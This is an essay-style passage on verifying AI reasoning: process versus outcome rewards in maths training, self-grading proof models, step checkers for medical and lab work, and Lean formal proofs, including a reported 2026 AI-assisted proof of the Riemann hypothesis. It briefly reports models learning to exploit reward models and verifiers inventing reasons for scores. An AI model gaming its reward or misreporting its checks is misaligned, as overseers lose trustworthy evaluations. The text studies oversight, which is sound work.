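In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers (outcome feedback) with feedback on each reasoning step (process feedback), using primary-school problems. Both led to similar rates of wrong answers, and outcome feedback required far fewer labels. But getting the reasoning right required process feedback or a reward model that approximated it. Their best results lowered the rate of wrong answers from a previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. The researchers recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

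*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used harder competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, which would have taken about 6,700 hours at 30 seconds per step. A model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model picked one.

| How the system chose a solution | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% |
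| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% |

The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They used their large process reward model in place of human labellers to produce two sets of labels, one for every step and one for whether the whole solution was right. A third set came from checking only the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, from one solution per problem to 200. Whole-solution labels also worked noticeably better than final-answer labels, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Some of the advantage of step labels over ordinary outcome training therefore came from judging solutions more accurately, and the rest came from identifying where they went wrong.

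These results compare the methods on equal numbers of solutions, which favours process labels because each solution takes about eleven of them. Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the return to final answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process rewards, which score intermediate steps, while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its 2025 paper lists them among the unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, since models label steps unreliably and people can't label enough of them. Finally, the model in training learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the process.

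DeepSeek concluded that a process reward model is good at ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but that its advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the computation it added. The DeepSeek-R1 paper doesn't quantify that extra computation. For problems with known answers, DeepSeek trained R1 using simple rules that checked the final answer.

This is consistent with the 2023 result, because a reward model that picks from 1,860 existing solutions can overrate only the flawed solutions in that set, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new solutions and reinforces whatever scores well. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the same warning about training directly on the scores of process reward models. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing process reward models typically fail to generalise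 to mathematics harder than the standard test sets, and do worse than language models simply prompted to criticise each step.

Training on outcomes can even teach a model to check steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reasons about a solution it didn't write and predicts whether the final answer is correct. It is rewarded only for the prediction, but examining the steps helps it predict, so it also gets better at checking them. This assumes that the validity of the steps determines whether the answer is correct. If a solution reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, the answer is correct although the step is invalid, and the same reward would teach the model to ignore the mistake.

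### A model that marks its own proofs

Outcome rewards don't work for most theorem proving, because there is no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a model on judgements of the reasoning itself. One model reads the whole proof, without dividing it into labelled steps, then lists any problems it finds and gives a score.

They started with 17,503 contest problems and trained models for three jobs:

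1. **Verifier.** Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as complete and rigorous (1), sound apart from minor errors or omissions (0.5) or fatally flawed (0). The verifier learns to predict the score, and its reward falls with the distance between its score and the experts'.
2. **Meta-verifier.** A verifier could give a bad proof the right score and invent the reason. Experts therefore also graded criticisms, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.
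3. **Generator.** It writes a proof and then assesses it in the same way as the verifier.

If the generator follows the required format, its reward is

0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*,

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the generator's own score, and *m* is the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator describes its faults accurately, and nothing if the generator calls it perfect.

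As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for experts to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof several times and had the meta-verifier repeatedly check any analysis that reported a problem. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score passed these checks, the proof received that score. If the checks confirmed no problems, it received a 1. Unclear cases were left out or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

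The procedure closely resembles iterated amplification, in that many calls to the current verifier and meta-verifier produce the labels that train the next verifier. It works because checking whether a reported gap exists is easier than finding it. Unlike in the distillation experiments with teams of agents, here a model helped produce its successor's training data. But two automated rounds are too few to tell whether errors would build up over twenty.

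With a large search, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts marked the final proofs.

Shao and colleagues don't report how much of the computation went into checking, but their description of the search gives a rough idea. For each problem, the model writes 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses in all. It then takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of its analyses, and writes a revised proof for every pair. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

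If an analysis takes as much computation as a proof, checking accounts for 98% of the computation in the first round. If an analysis takes a tenth as much, checking still accounts for 86%. When every revised proof also gets 64 analyses, a full search involves more than 8,000 proofs and half a million analyses. This takes far more computation than writing a single proof, but a single attempt often fails on problems this hard.

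Running many checks is therefore useful if they fail independently. If one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses have a 3.8% chance of all missing it. But the same model wrote the proof and all the analyses, so they may share mistakes, as MAKER's votes sometimes did.

### Medical notes and laboratory protocols

Researchers have also applied step-by-step checking to work that has no answer key. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) treats a doctor's note as a series of steps. In one example, a generated note included an invented ibuprofen treatment for a patient with neck strain, and the reward model gave this step a 0.7% probability of being correct. The treatment plan also left out an MRI scan. Scoring each sentence individually couldn't catch this omission, so the system needed a separate score for completeness, which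 was about 11%. The judges in Ought's film-review experiment had the same difficulty because they couldn't see evidence that was missing.

*BioPRM* (2026) checks protocols for biological experiments. Its verifier judges each step, identifies the type of error, and separately judges the whole protocol. Both systems combine judgements of the parts with a judgement of the whole, which a pure decomposition tree is meant to avoid. They also depend on labels that are harder to obtain than those for school mathematics, because someone has to know whether a step is medically or biologically sound.

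Ordinary programs can do some of this checking with much less compute. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each step against a declared description of the operation's inputs and outputs. Such checks need no labelled steps and no learned judge that a model could exploit. But a program can confirm that a treatment plan contains a dose in milligrams without confirming that the dose is right. In formal mathematics, a program can check that every step is fully correct.

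### Formal proofs as complete decompositions

A proof written for people skips steps that the reader can fill in. A formal proof spells out everything in a language that a computer can check. Lean, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates to 2013, is one such language. Here is a complete Lean proof that if A is true, then B implies A:

```
example (A B : Prop) : A → (B → A) :=
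  fun a _ => a
```

The first line states the claim. The second line takes a proof *a* of A and a proof of B, and returns only *a*. Lean's kernel, a small program that applies the basic rules of logic, confirms that *a* is a proof of A.

A large formal proof is a decomposition tree with the theorem at the root, lemmas below it, and axioms and rules of logic at the bottom. Once someone has proved a lemma, other proofs can refer to it by name, so named lemmas serve the same purpose as the notebook in HCH.

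With formal proofs, developers also don't have to choose between outcome and process rewards. They can reward a model for producing a file that Lean accepts, and Lean accepts a file only if every step of the proof is valid. End-to-end training on this outcome therefore rewards correct reasoning without anyone having to label the steps.

The de Bruijn factor, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof. In 2000, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk found it to be about four in three examples. If it stayed at four for proofs of any length, formal proofs would grow only in proportion to human ones. But the factor may vary a lot between subjects. Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), suspects that it is very large in theoretical computer science, where human proofs presumably leave out more detail.

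The main burden of formalisation was human time rather than the length of the code. The mathematician Floris van Doorn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising one page of a textbook could take days or weeks, even when the system already contained all the necessary concepts. The page might become only four pages of code, but a person who could read it in an hour would need dozens of hours to formalise it. AI systems that write Lean have removed most of this human work.

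### One theorem, two very different trees

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

Nobody could have read the proof, but the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, certified it as correct within a day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

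In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that he ran his own checks of the proof at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. One of the programs he used, an independent kernel called nanoda, checked all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, lemmas and similar units) on which the theorems depend. The proof also covers a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis.

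On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions they had produced with Claude. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), one is meant to be readable and has about 300,000 lines, while the other is meant to be compact and has about 76,000. All three versions prove the same results, but the original is about 220 times as long as the compact one, so its length is very weak evidence of how long a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to be.

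Most of the excess wasn't easy to remove. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes a volunteer project that deleted code the final theorems never used, but this would have saved only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau instead replaced definitions with their full contents, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. This exposed simplifications that spanned multiple files. He then packed the proof into definitions again. Some parts needed new arguments.

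An overseer who looks at one subquestion at a time would have trouble finding either kind of saving. Each of the 175,187 files may be reasonable given what it is meant to prove, even if a different plan would make most of them unnecessary. Sernau's team removed the excess by looking at many pieces together.

People have also begun to write the argument out in ordinary mathematical language, which allows a rough estimate of the de Bruijn factor. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two such accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. If a page holds 45 lines, the factors are:

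| Lean version | Lines | Factor for 1,155 pages | Factor for 1,687 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 330 | 220 |
| Readable | 300,000 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Compact | 76,000 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

AI largely wrote the accounts, and nobody has independently reviewed them in full. A more experienced author might need far fewer pages, which would raise all the factors. But the factor ranges from 1 to 330 for a single theorem, so it depends heavily on who wrote the two proofs.

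The compact version may also not be the best for oversight. The readable version is four times as long because Sernau's team wanted people to be able to follow it. If a computer does all the checking, the extra length is only a small disadvantage.

### Why checking was so cheap

Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that nanoda accepted the full 17-million-line proof in less than 28 minutes. Based on Rubinstein's count of declarations, that is about 900 declarations per second. A person who spent one minute on each would need 12 years of full-time work and, at a 1% error rate, would misjudge nearly 15,000 of them.

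Preparing the proof for the kernel takes longer. ITHome reports that compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, while the compact version took one or two hours on an ordinary computer. Reducing the size of the tree therefore saved computation, but even the original tree was practical to compile. If humans had been checking the proof, a 220-fold difference would have determined whether they could check it at all.

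Lean's kernel checks every step, so Lean doesn't need the sampling or opposing debaters that the theoretical guarantees for debate depend on. The kernel would reject an obfuscated argument with one false step in a million. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

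People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. This took little work for the Riemann hypothesis, since the statement is short and experts had vetted it before the proof existed. The work grows if a proof relies on outside results. On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method that assumes three published theorems without proving them in Lean. Root.cz reports that the code compiles, but that someone still has to confirm that the assumptions match the published theorems. Three comparisons are manageable, and their number doesn't grow with the length of the rest of the proof.

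People have also become certain of the result before understanding it. Rubinstein's draft explanation is 265 pages long and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. An overseer who wanted to know why the hypothesis is true, not just whether it is, would still need people to work through the argument.

All of this requires a precise statement to prove and an explicit argument for it. The choice between two transit systems doesn't come with such a statement, and an explicit argument for a network's prediction of a boiling point may not exist.
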